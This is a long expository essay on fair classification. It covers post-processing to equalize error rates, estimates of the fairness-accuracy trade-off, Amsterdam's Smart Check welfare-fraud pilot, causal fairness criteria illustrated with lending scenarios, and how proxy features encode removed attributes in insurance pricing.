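Many organisations don't record race or sex, or can't use them when making decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the most accurate rule for a decision maker who has the attribute in the training data but can't use it afterwards. For the same situation, *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) presents a method that estimates each person's group from the other features.

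Chen and colleagues' method starts from ordinary yes-or-no decisions and works out which ones to reverse. Reversing a decision lowers expected accuracy by the chance that the decision was right minus the chance that it was wrong. For an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying, the loss is 10 percentage points, and for one with a 95% chance it is 90. Reversing a decision also changes the gaps between the groups' error rates, by an amount that depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group and to repay. The method divides the effect on each gap by the loss in accuracy, which gives every person two "bias scores", one for true positives and one for false positives. It reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the estimated probabilities are right, a rule of this form is the most accurate one for any permitted gap.

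The new method was tested on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "attractive" and "big nose". A model that predicted the label "attractive" was right 81.9% of the time, but its error rates differed between men and women by up to 23.8 percentage points. The new method reduced the gap to 4.0 points with an accuracy of 79.3%. The method of Hardt and colleagues reduced it to 3.8 points, but accuracy fell to 71.7%. Across six such tasks, the new method at its strictest setting lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points, and the method of Hardt and colleagues lowered it by 3.9 to 10.6. These results don't contradict the proof that R* and the group are enough, because the model that both methods started from was not R*.

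The comparison favours guessing a person's sex, because a photograph usually reveals it. The new method did relatively poorly on the COMPAS data, and Chen and colleagues think that the sample of 5,278 people was too small to estimate race and reoffending reliably. The older method, which was given each person's race, did not have this problem.

A lender that adopts such a method guesses every applicant's group instead of asking for it. An applicant whose file resembles those of another group gets the treatment meant for that group. This could be worse for applicants than being asked, particularly if they don't know the lender is guessing.

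### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

A lender may accept a small gap in error rates to preserve accuracy. Zeng and colleagues proved that, for a single gap such as the one in true positive rates, each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, so closing the last few points reduces accuracy the most.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, showed how to estimate the lowest possible error for any permitted gap. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of the target, with no features and no new model. Take a lender that considers both mistakes equally bad and so starts with a threshold of 50%. Under equal opportunity, the best rule raises the threshold for the favoured group and lowers it for the other:

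threshold = 1 / (2 − λ/π) for the favoured group, and 1 / (2 + λ/π) for the other

Here π is the share of the whole population who belong to that group and repay, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 75% and 60%, π is 0.375 and 0.30 respectively. Setting λ to 0.05 gives thresholds of 53.6% and 46.2%. The method is to find the λ that leaves exactly the permitted gap, then calculate the error rate at the resulting thresholds.

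A lender can compare its own model with this estimate. If the model is wrong in 12% of cases and the lowest attainable error rate for the same gap is 9%, better modelling could remove at most three percentage points, and any further reduction would require better data. The estimate depends on the probabilities supplied, which in practice usually come from another model. Sharma and colleagues report that the estimate stayed below the error of rival methods even with noisy probabilities from a simple regression on census data. They cover equal opportunity and demographic parity, but not equalized odds.

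Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, addressed the weakness that Woodworth and colleagues had found. A company may have to meet a stricter fairness standard after training a large model, when retraining would be too expensive. Their method shapes the model's internal representation of people during training so that later corrections reduce accuracy less. In their experiments, it did about as well as methods that retrain the model for every new standard. They worked with demographic parity, so the result doesn't yet extend to error rates.

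### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried to even out the errors of a model called Smart Check, which screened welfare applications for possible mistakes or fraud. Here Y = 1 means an application deserves investigation, so a false positive is a person investigated without cause. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features and leaving out sex, nationality and age.

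Leaving nationality out of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model did not equalize its error rates. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the first version of the model with the city's help. Among people whose applications were in order, the model flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.9% of Dutch nationals. Among people whose applications deserved investigation, the published figures imply that it flagged about 59% of those without Dutch nationality and about 44% of Dutch nationals. Yet a flag was slightly more reliable for people without Dutch nationality, since 33.3% of their flags were wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch nationals.

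The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. Equalized odds instead requires equal false positive rates, which count only people whose applications were in order. In the data behind these figures, that was about 53% of Dutch nationals and 40% of others. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each whole group, its false positive rates would still have been 26% and 34%.

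To reach its goal, the city changed the weights of the training data. Applications that warranted investigation counted for less if they came from people with a non-Western nationality and for more if they came from people with a Western one. For applications that were in order, the weights were reversed. The city used nationality in training but not when it scored new applicants. Before this change, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged in a test without consequences for applicants. The new weights nearly closed this gap, but the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. In the *Researchworthiness* entry of its public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost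 all sensitive characteristics.

The city then ran a pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 real applications, and the differences reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not clearly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a consultancy.

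Lighthouse Reports could not say for certain what had gone wrong. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was probably too low. That would explain the extra flags but not why the gap reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance, because each group had so few applications. The method of Hardt and colleagues might have had the same problem, because it also sets its thresholds from past scores and outcomes. When new applicants differ from old ones, error rates can diverge again.

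Some critics would have objected even if the correction had lasted. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates called it disproportionate to run the algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. Stopping the model did not remove bias, because the city went back to caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

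### Levelling down and the incentive to predict better

To "level down" is to make some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off. Equal opportunity can level down in the invented table. The bank's cheapest way to comply is to lower group a's true positive rate from 90% to 75%, the rate in group b. The bank then refuses 45 good borrowers in group a whom it would have accepted before, and nobody in group b gains a loan. In the credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues found that non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get loans under equalized odds than under equal opportunity.

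They reply that the lender shares the loss, so it has an incentive to predict better. They add that this incentive is much stronger under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, because the cost of predicting badly for a small group does not shrink in proportion to the group's size.

We can check this with the bank's figures. Suppose better data on group b would let the bank approve 90% of its good borrowers instead of 75%, with no more bad loans. The table shows the extra profit the bank would make, which is the most it would pay for the data. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with group b at a tenth of its size.

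| | Group b has 400 applicants | Group b has 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 36 | 3.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 61 | 29 |
| Equalized odds | 21 | 19 |

When group b is small, the bank has far more reason to buy the data under either criterion than for profit alone. Under equalized odds, the data's value hardly depends on the group's size, as Hardt and colleagues argued. But when the groups are equally large, the data are worth less to the bank under equalized odds than with no rule, because once its predictions for group b improve, it must also improve those for group a to gain the full benefit. Equal opportunity gives the bank a stronger incentive than equalized odds in both columns. If the bank bought the data under equal opportunity, the 45 good borrowers in group a would regain their loans and 36 more in group b would get one.

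But Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only to lenders that can no longer improve their features or data. By then the incentive can't produce further improvements, and the good borrowers whom the correction excludes stay excluded. A regulator could still defend the rule because it leads lenders to improve their features and data before they reach that point, but would have to weigh this against the loans that good borrowers lose in the meantime.

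## Two situations that error rates cannot tell apart

In Scenario I, the corrected score removes the effect of group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro built a second example, Scenario II, in which the same correction brings group membership into a score that had not used it. They proved that no comparison of scores, outcomes and groups can show which of the two situations a lender is in.

### When repayment depends only on wealth

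In Scenario II, the groups differ in wealth, X3, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. Y and A again take the values +1 and −1, and half of the applicants belong to each group. The chance of repaying is

Pr{Y = +1 | X3 = x} = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

which is 50% at a wealth of 0, 88% at +1 and 12% at −1. In group +1, 88% of people have a wealth scattered around +2, and the rest are scattered around 0. In group −1, 88% are scattered around −2 and the rest around 0.

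The most accurate score is R* = X3, which ignores the group. Hardt and colleagues wrote that using it "does not naturally seem directly discriminatory". Yet it fails equalized odds, because repayers in group +1 are wealthier on average than repayers in group −1. With a cut-off at zero, nearly all repayers in group +1 get loans but only half of those in group −1 do, just as under R* in Scenario I.

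The corrected score is R̃ = X3 − A, which subtracts one point for everyone in group +1 and adds one point for everyone in group −1. The table shows how this affects two equally wealthy applicants when the cut-off is zero.

| | Applicant from group +1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 73% | 73% |
| Most accurate score, R* | 0.5, accepted | 0.5, accepted |
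| Corrected score, R̃ | −0.5, refused | 1.5, accepted |

The lender gets the same decisions if it keeps R* and moves the cut-off from t to t + A, so that members of group +1 need a wealth above +1 and members of group −1 need only a wealth above −1. (The paper prints t − A, which would move the cut-offs in the wrong direction.)

Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action. They again defend it by citing the "burden of uncertainty", which makes the score more closely related to the group than repayment is. In this example, the correlation with the group is 0.83 for R* and 0.76 for repayment. The refused applicant could answer that the lender knew their wealth, which was all that mattered, and refused them because of their group.

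Ignoring group membership also has different effects in the two scenarios. In Scenario I, a lender that deletes both the group and its stand-in, language, satisfies equalized odds without any correction, because only the financial record is left. In Scenario II, deleting the group changes nothing, because R* never used it, and the lender needs to know the group to equalize the error rates.

### Why the data are identical

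Hardt and colleagues proved that Y, A, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, meaning that any combination of their values is as common in one scenario as in the other. The proof compares the scenarios one quantity at a time.

The groups are the same size in both scenarios, and R* has the same distribution within each group. In Scenario I, R* is A + X2, and the financial record X2 is Y plus random noise, so R* is A + Y plus noise. In group +1, scores are therefore scattered around 1 + 1 = 2 for the 88% who repay and around 1 − 1 = 0 for the 12% who default. Wealth in group +1 has the same distribution in Scenario II, because Hardt and colleagues chose it to match. The distributions also match in group −1, where scores are scattered around 0 for those who repay and around −2 for those who default.

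The chance of repaying, given the score and the group, is also the same in both scenarios. The log-odds of repaying are 2(A + X2) in Scenario I and 2·X3 in Scenario II. Both equal 2R*, so the group adds no information once R* is known. Finally, the corrected score is R* − A in both scenarios, which equals X2 in Scenario I and X3 − A in Scenario II.

An auditor with unlimited records of groups, scores and outcomes would therefore find the same error rates, approval rates and calibration in both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues call tests that use only this information oblivious. An oblivious test that flagged R* as profiling in Scenario I would also flag a lender that looked only at wealth.

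Seeing the features may not help either. Suppose the file has columns for language (X1), financial activity (X2) and wealth (X3), and that X3 = X1 + X2 for everyone. Financial activity may be a real measurement and "wealth" a sum computed from the other two columns, or wealth may be the real measurement and "financial activity" the result of subtracting X1 from it. The numbers fit both accounts, so the auditor has to know what the columns mean.

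A file that records only financial activity or only wealth could be more informative than one that records both. With only financial activity, the auditor would find that activity is unrelated to group among repayers and among defaulters, as in Scenario I. With only wealth, the auditor would find that repayment is unrelated to group among equally wealthy people, as in Scenario II. When the file has both columns, both patterns hold, so the auditor cannot use them to tell the scenarios apart.

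Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that such patterns reflect the causal structure and do not arise because effects happen to cancel. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which Hardt co-wrote, points out that the two scenarios can match only if faithfulness fails. The paper argues that such failures are to be expected with predictors, because people design scores to produce these patterns. For example, a designer builds R̃ to be unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome.

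### Counterfactual fairness

The two scenarios have different causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Scenario I, group membership affects repayment, which affects financial activity. In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, which affects repayment. Read literally, the graph for Scenario I has future repayment causing past financial activity. This makes sense only if Y stands for a lasting trait, such as reliability, that affects both past financial activity and later repayment.

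Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ(b) for the prediction that someone would have received as a member of group b. The criterion is

Pr{Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ(b) = y | X = x, A = a}, for every y, x, a and b

The calculation takes three steps. The analyst first uses the person's actual record to infer the background factors that group membership did not cause, then changes the person's group, and finally recalculates everything that the group affects, including the prediction.

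An applicant from group +1 with a wealth of 0.5 is poorer than 86% of that group, and R* leads to a loan. Suppose the same background factors would have placed this person at the same rank in group −1. Their wealth would then have been about −3.0, and R* would have led to a refusal. R* is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it never uses the group.

A score is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that group membership does not cause. When no other factor influences both the group and the score, a counterfactually fair rule must approve both groups at the same rate. With a cut-off at zero, R* approves 92% of group +1 and 8% of group −1, and R̃ approves 76% and 24%. Both scores therefore fail in both scenarios, so counterfactual fairness does not separate the scenarios either.

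Even a perfect predictor can be unfair by the standard of Kusner and colleagues. They describe people who default because they lost out on work to an employer's prejudice. A bank that predicted these defaults would treat these people differently than if they had belonged to another group. Hardt and colleagues would not call this discriminatory, so the disagreement is about whether a lender may act on a real difference in repayment when other people's injustice caused it.

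Counterfactual fairness can also require the use of the protected attribute. In an example from the same paper, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that sees only car colour charges them too much. If it also knows race, it can work out how much of a driver's preference for red comes from race and how much suggests aggression. With simple linear relationships, car colour X = αA + βU and accidents Y = γU, where U is aggression, the best prediction is

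Ŷ = (γ/β)·X − (αγ/β)·A = γU

The formula uses race only to remove race's effect on car colour. In this case, the most accurate score uses race and is counterfactually fair, while the score that omits race is not.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all three. In one version, they subtracted the part of each student's earlier grades and test score that race and sex predicted, then used what was left. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was only modestly higher, at 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a blind model and 0.873 for a model that used race and sex freely. The fairness of the result depends on whether the subtracted part reflected bias or differences in preparation that a law school may consider.

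### Accepting some causal paths

Most lenders would say they may consider wealth even if group membership affects it. Path-specific criteria allow this by forbidding only some of the causal paths from group membership to the decision.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) cites a 14% difference in admission rates in favour of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for this their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own will accept an effect of sex on admission that runs through that choice, but a direct effect would still be objectionable. Plečko and Bareinboim add that society may be at fault for the incentives behind those choices, even if the university did not discriminate.

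Kilbertus and colleagues use the term "resolving variable" for a variable, such as department choice, that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path runs from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

Suppose we accept both wealth and repayment as resolving variables. In Scenario II, R* is then acceptable because the group influences it only through wealth, but the corrected score is not, because the lender subtracts A directly. In Scenario I, R* is unacceptable because it uses the group directly, while the corrected score is acceptable because it depends on the group only through repayment. This matches the intuitions that Hardt and colleagues had about the two scenarios.

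The result depends on accepting wealth as a resolving variable. Someone may refuse to do so if the wealth gap comes from discrimination in hiring or housing, and then R* fails in Scenario II as well. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after people have agreed on the resolving variables, no test based only on observed data can determine in general whether R* or R̃ shows unresolved discrimination.

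A finer version of the idea separates causal routes that run through the same feature. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects schooling, and schooling affects the score in two ways, by preparing students for college and by giving them practice at taking tests. The college might accept the effect of preparation but reject the effect of test practice. To check its policy, it would ask what score each applicant would have had with the test practice typical of another race but their own preparation. The policy passes if using these scores in place of the actual ones leaves the average decision the same.

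A designer usually needs the protected attribute to remove only the objectionable part of a feature. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear examples, the designer can use the attribute to subtract its unacceptable influence and keep the rest of the feature. Without the attribute, the designer may have to discard the whole feature, including the part that everyone accepts.

### Causal equal protection

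Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, try to combine causal reasoning with equal error rates. They write about criminal trials, where Y = 1 means the defendant is guilty and a false positive is a wrongful conviction.

They argue that equal error rates can hide a clear bias. Suppose a jury convicts 20% of innocent white defendants when the evidence is moderate, and 40% of innocent Black defendants when the evidence is the same. Prosecutors charge white people only when the evidence is at least moderate, but also charge many Black people on evidence so weak that the jury always acquits. If 200 innocent Black defendants are tried, 100 on moderate evidence and 100 on weak evidence, the jury convicts 40 of them. The wrongful conviction rate is then 20% for both races, though Black defendants facing moderate evidence could complain that the jury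 judged them more harshly.

Causal equal protection asks what would happen to innocent people if we could change their group and nothing else about their innocence:

Pr{C = 1 | do(A = 1), do(Y = 0)} = Pr{C = 1 | do(A = 0), do(Y = 0)}

C = 1 means the person is convicted, and do(Y = 0) means intervening to make the person innocent, which removes the arrows into Y and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Equalized odds has the same form, but it conditions on innocence instead of intervening to produce it.

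The difference matters because evidence can be an effect of the crime or a possible cause of it. Fingerprints at the scene are diagnostic evidence, since the crime caused them. A violent childhood, a possible cause of crime, is predictive evidence. If the defendant had not committed the crime, the fingerprints would not be there, but the childhood would be the same. If poverty exposes children to violence, courts that treat such a childhood as evidence of guilt make wrongful convictions more likely for people who grew up poor. Di Bello and colleagues consider this unfair. They do not object when a defendant's race affects the verdict only by affecting what the defendant did.

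Di Bello and colleagues' principle sometimes requires the use of race. Suppose that, because of segregation, Black people live closer to places with a lot of crime, so witnesses more often report seeing innocent Black people near a crime scene. They would have the court give such testimony less weight against Black defendants, to cancel the extra risk of mistaken conviction.

The principle also applies to the two lending scenarios, with default in place of innocence. In Scenario I, financial activity is diagnostic. If we make someone a defaulter and then change their group, their chance of a loan is the group's false positive rate, so it stays the same under R̃ but not under R*. In Scenario II, wealth comes before repayment, so making someone a defaulter leaves their wealth unchanged. Their chance of a loan is then the group's overall approval rate, which differs between the groups under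 both scores, so both fail the principle, even though R̃ satisfies equalized odds.

The table collects the verdicts, reading the two graphs causally.

| Criterion | R* in I | R̃ in I | R* in II | R̃ in II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No unresolved discrimination, accepting wealth and repayment | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
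| Causal equal protection | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

In Scenario II, R* is acceptable only under the criterion that allows the use of wealth. Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far their argument extends beyond trials, and lending is a hard case for it. A trial concerns a past event that may have left traces, whereas a bank is asking about the future, so nearly all of its evidence is predictive. A principle of distrusting such evidence whenever group membership affects it would rule out most of what banks use.

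### Disputes over the graph

Causal criteria give clear answers only when people agree on the causal graph, and data can't always settle disagreements about it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind counterfactual claims are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable. They recommend treating the equations as conjectures that new data may overturn.

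What an applicant's wealth would have been in the other group can depend heavily on the equations. If people keep their rank when they change groups, the applicant with a wealth of 0.5 would have had a wealth of about −3.0 in group −1. Another model produces exactly the same data, with wealth as the sum of the group, a factor V that is +1 more often in group +1, and random noise. Under this model, if the noise and the background causes of V stay the same, the applicant's wealth in group −1 would have been −1.5 with a probability of 37%, or −3.5 with a probability of 63%. No data on groups, wealth and repayment could show which model is right.

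Kilbertus and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by studying the effects of interventions on whole populations rather than individual counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues reply that the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. They also point to methods that enforce approximate fairness under several rival models at once, which helps if one of those models is correct.

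Defenders of the causal approach can argue that oblivious tests also rely on assumptions but leave them unstated. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that statistical measures can't separate causal mechanisms even with unlimited data, and they want social scientists, policymakers and legal experts to help draw the causal graphs. A lender that has to defend its graph in public must at least say why it thinks the groups repay at different rates, though it also has an interest in drawing a graph that makes its own score look fair.

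### Whether race can be a cause

Some critics doubt that a graph can include race at all. Researchers can estimate a drug's effect by giving it to some people and not to others, but nobody can assign race in this way. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that an analyst has to specify what "changing an individual's race" means. It might mean changing how an official perceives someone, or changing the person's family, neighbourhood and schooling from birth, in which case it is unclear whether they would still be the same person.

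*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) includes the related criticism that counterfactual fairness implicitly keeps a person's other features the same when it changes race or gender. This does not quite fit the definition by Kusner and colleagues, which lets everything that the attribute affects change with it, such as test scores in the law school example. Only the background variables, which the attribute does not affect, stay the same. Someone has to decide which variables those are, and a critic who thinks that race shapes nearly everything about a life will include very few.

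Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes. Each of these may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Researchers make one such change when they send employers identical job applications under different names. This measures how perceived race affects the employer, an effect that is well defined but much narrower than the effect of race on an applicant's wealth.

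Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on a proxy instead, such as a name or the languages spoken at home. In Scenario I, if the lender uses language in place of the group, changing an applicant's language from +1 to −1 lowers R* by two points, without anyone having to imagine the applicant as a different race. In Scenario II, R* contains no such proxy, unless we count wealth as one. Di Bello and colleagues sketch another option, in which race determines how strongly the variables in the graph affect each other, rather than being one of those variables. They leave the details for later work.

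### Policies that are worse for everyone

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if everyone agrees on the graph. They consider a college that wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse, and they allow people to disagree about how much diversity matters. They prove that policies satisfying the common causal criteria are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone who values both aims, however they weigh them, would prefer another available policy. "Almost always" is a technical term meaning that the exceptions are negligible among all the ways the population could be.

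Counterfactual fairness can even force the college to admit people by lottery. Suppose there are two races, the college sees only race and test score, and each applicant could have had any of the possible scores as a member of the other race. The criterion requires the applicants with the highest chance of admission to have a chance equal to the average over all the scores they might have had in the other race. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone of the other race must have that same highest chance. By the same argument in reverse, everyone of the first race must have it too.

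A college can easily improve on such a lottery. Suppose 800 applicants from one group and 200 from an underrepresented group compete for 500 places. A lottery admits about 400 and 100. The college could instead admit the 400 from the first group and the 100 from the second who are most likely to graduate, which keeps the class as diverse and produces more graduates. It could also admit the best 390 and 110, which would make the class more diverse and probably still produce more graduates than the lottery.

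The argument for a lottery does not apply to every causal model. In the version of the law school model that subtracts the effects of race and sex, the background factors can be worked out exactly from an applicant's record. Each applicant therefore has only one alternative record, and the school can still rank people. The broader result about dominated policies also covers a causal version of equalized odds, which compares people who would graduate if admitted. In the expanded version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that such criteria can harm the groups they were meant to protect.

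They propose choosing policies by their consequences instead. In the college example, the better policies give applicants with the same score different chances of admission depending on their group. Someone who thinks fairness limits how a college may treat individuals, whatever the overall results, can accept the theorem and still reject those policies. In Scenario II, the applicant from group +1 who loses a loan under the corrected score might object to them for the same reason.

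## How other features stand in for a removed attribute

In Scenario I, a lender that deletes each applicant's group but keeps their language gives everyone the same score as before, because language matches the group exactly. Few real files contain a feature that reliable, but many contain hundreds of features that each differ slightly between groups, and a model can combine them to guess the group accurately.

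### Redundant encoding

*Classification* notes that, when the chapter was written, Americans who visited Pinterest were slightly more likely than others to be women. One visit is too weak a clue to reveal a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues.

Weak clues about a person's group add up quickly. Suppose two groups are equally large, and every feature follows a bell curve in both, with the groups' averages only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Suppose also that the features are independent within each group. The table shows how often the best guess about a person's group is right.

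| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Real features overlap, so each new one usually adds less than this.

When other features in the data together reveal a removed attribute, such as group membership, computer scientists call it redundant encoding. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. If knowing the group would reduce those errors, a combination of features that tracks the group will too, so the model can learn to use that combination without being instructed to. When the features identify the group almost perfectly, a model trained without the attribute gives nearly the same scores as one trained with it.

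*Classification* describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry is correlated with income in the United States, so the predictions would be better than chance. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove this information, because many others also carry it.

Some datasets encode the group poorly, as the breast cancer data did with race. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how fully the other features encode a protected attribute by training a second model to predict the attribute from all of them. A model that could only guess would have an AUC of 0.5. The second model's AUC was 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays, 0.93 for sex in Adult (a standard set of US census records), and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

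Ceccon and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a bias against a group even when group membership is not an input. In the training data, they changed the labels of some members of the disadvantaged group from the good outcome to the bad one, then tested the model on unaltered records. In the Adult data, the good outcome is an income above $50,000. Before any relabeling, the model's true positive rate was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap grew to 21 points when they relabeled 20% of the high-earning women, and to 55 points when they relabeled all of them. Since the model did not receive sex, it could single out women only through other features that indicated their sex.

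In another set of census records, the other features predicted race much less well, with an AUC of 0.68. Relabeling every employed member of the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points, and the model also became worse at recognising employed white people. Differences between the two datasets could explain part of the weaker effect, but relabeling also had less effect when the researchers removed the strongest proxies from a single dataset one at a time.

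### Why a blind model overstates a feature's effect

A feature can stand in for the group even if it identifies the group only roughly and has a real effect of its own. Suppose an insurer is forecasting who will make a claim, so Y = 1 is now the bad outcome. The risk is

Pr{Y = 1 | X, A} = 0.10 + 0.05·X + 0.10·A

X might be 1 for customers who live in a city and 0 for everyone else. Half of all customers have X = 1. A is 1 for 80% of these customers and for 20% of the rest.

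A blind model can only learn the average risk at each value of X:

X = 1: 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.23

X = 0: 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.12

Living in a city therefore appears to raise the risk by 0.11, although its own effect is only 0.05. The other 0.06 is the effect of A (0.10) multiplied by the difference in the share of people with A = 1 (0.8 − 0.2). Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

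The blind forecasts are correct as averages, since 23% of city residents make a claim. But a city resident with A = 0 has a risk of 15%. The forecast for this person is 8 points too high because most city residents have A = 1.

### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy that removes the stand-in effect but keeps the feature. Lindholm and colleagues developed the same idea for insurance. The insurer first fits a model that includes A, which separates the effect of X from the effect of A. It then averages the model's forecasts over the groups, using the same mix of groups for every customer:

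averaged forecast at x = Σₐ Pr{Y = 1 | X = x, A = a} × Pr{A = a}

In the example, half of all customers have A = 1. The forecast for city residents is therefore 0.20, halfway between 0.25 and 0.15, and the forecast for others is 0.15, halfway between 0.20 and 0.10. The difference is now 0.05, the effect of X alone.

| | Customers per 1,000 | Most accurate score | Blind | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
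| X = 1, A = 1 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| X = 1, A = 0 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| X = 0, A = 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| X = 0, A = 0 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The blind forecast averages the same risks but weights each group's risk by that group's share among people with the same X. It gives group 1 a weight of 80% for a city resident and 20% for anyone else, so it in effect uses X to estimate the customer's group. Averaging instead gives each group a fixed weight of 50%.

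*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that causal arguments can justify this replacement under certain assumptions about how claims arise. In the simplest case, the group affects both where people live and how often they claim, and nothing else affects both. The averaged forecast of 0.20 is then the share of customers who would claim if everyone lived in a city.

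### What averaging costs

Averaging makes the forecasts less accurate than the blind model's, but more accurate than they would be if X were deleted. A flat forecast of 17.5% for everyone, which ignores both X and A, has a mean squared error of 0.1444. The most accurate score reduces this error by 0.0046. The blind model achieves 65% of that reduction, and the averaged forecast achieves 46%. Pope and Sydnor similarly argue that their method keeps accuracy that an insurer would lose by banning contentious variables.

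The insurer may also lose customers if it uses averaging. City residents would make 23 claims per 100 people but pay premiums that cover only 20, while others would make 12 claims per 100 and pay for 15. A competitor with a blind model could attract the second group with lower prices, unless a regulator required every insurer to use averaging.

In this example, the averaged prices cover the claims. They might not if the effect of A depended on X. For example, if A raised the risk by 0.10 only for city residents, the averaged prices would cover 15 claims per 100 customers, but 16.5 would occur. *A multi-task network approach* points out that an insurer can choose weights other than the groups' actual shares, such as weights that make total prices match total claims.

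The insurer needs to know A to fit the model, although not to price a new customer, and many companies don't collect it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies how to apply the remedy when the insurer has only a privacy-protected version of the attribute. If 10% of the group labels in the example were wrong at random, the fitted effect of X would be about 0.078, so the remedy would leave nearly half of the stand-in effect in place.

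Averaging also does not generally produce equalized odds. Suppose the insurer refuses to cover anyone whose forecast is above 17.5%. Under both the blind and the averaged forecasts, it refuses all city residents and accepts everyone else. Among people who would make a claim, it refuses 83% of those with A = 1 and 27% of those with A = 0. Among people who would not, it refuses 79% and 19%. Averaging changes the prices but not these refusals, because the forecast for X = 1 remains higher than the forecast for X = 0.

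Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, presented a model that is free of proxy discrimination but conflicts with group criteria such as equalized odds. They called this puzzling and asked for feedback on whether such criteria are useful for insurance prices. The conflict is less puzzling because the two aims differ. The model's averaging stops a feature from standing in for the protected attribute, while equalized odds also restricts the effect of features that predict in their own right.

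Averaging A out of the most accurate score produces a score that satisfies equalized odds in lending Scenario I but not in Scenario II. In Scenario I, the averaged score ranks applicants by their financial records alone, as the corrected score does. In Scenario II, the most accurate score depends only on wealth, so averaging doesn't change it.

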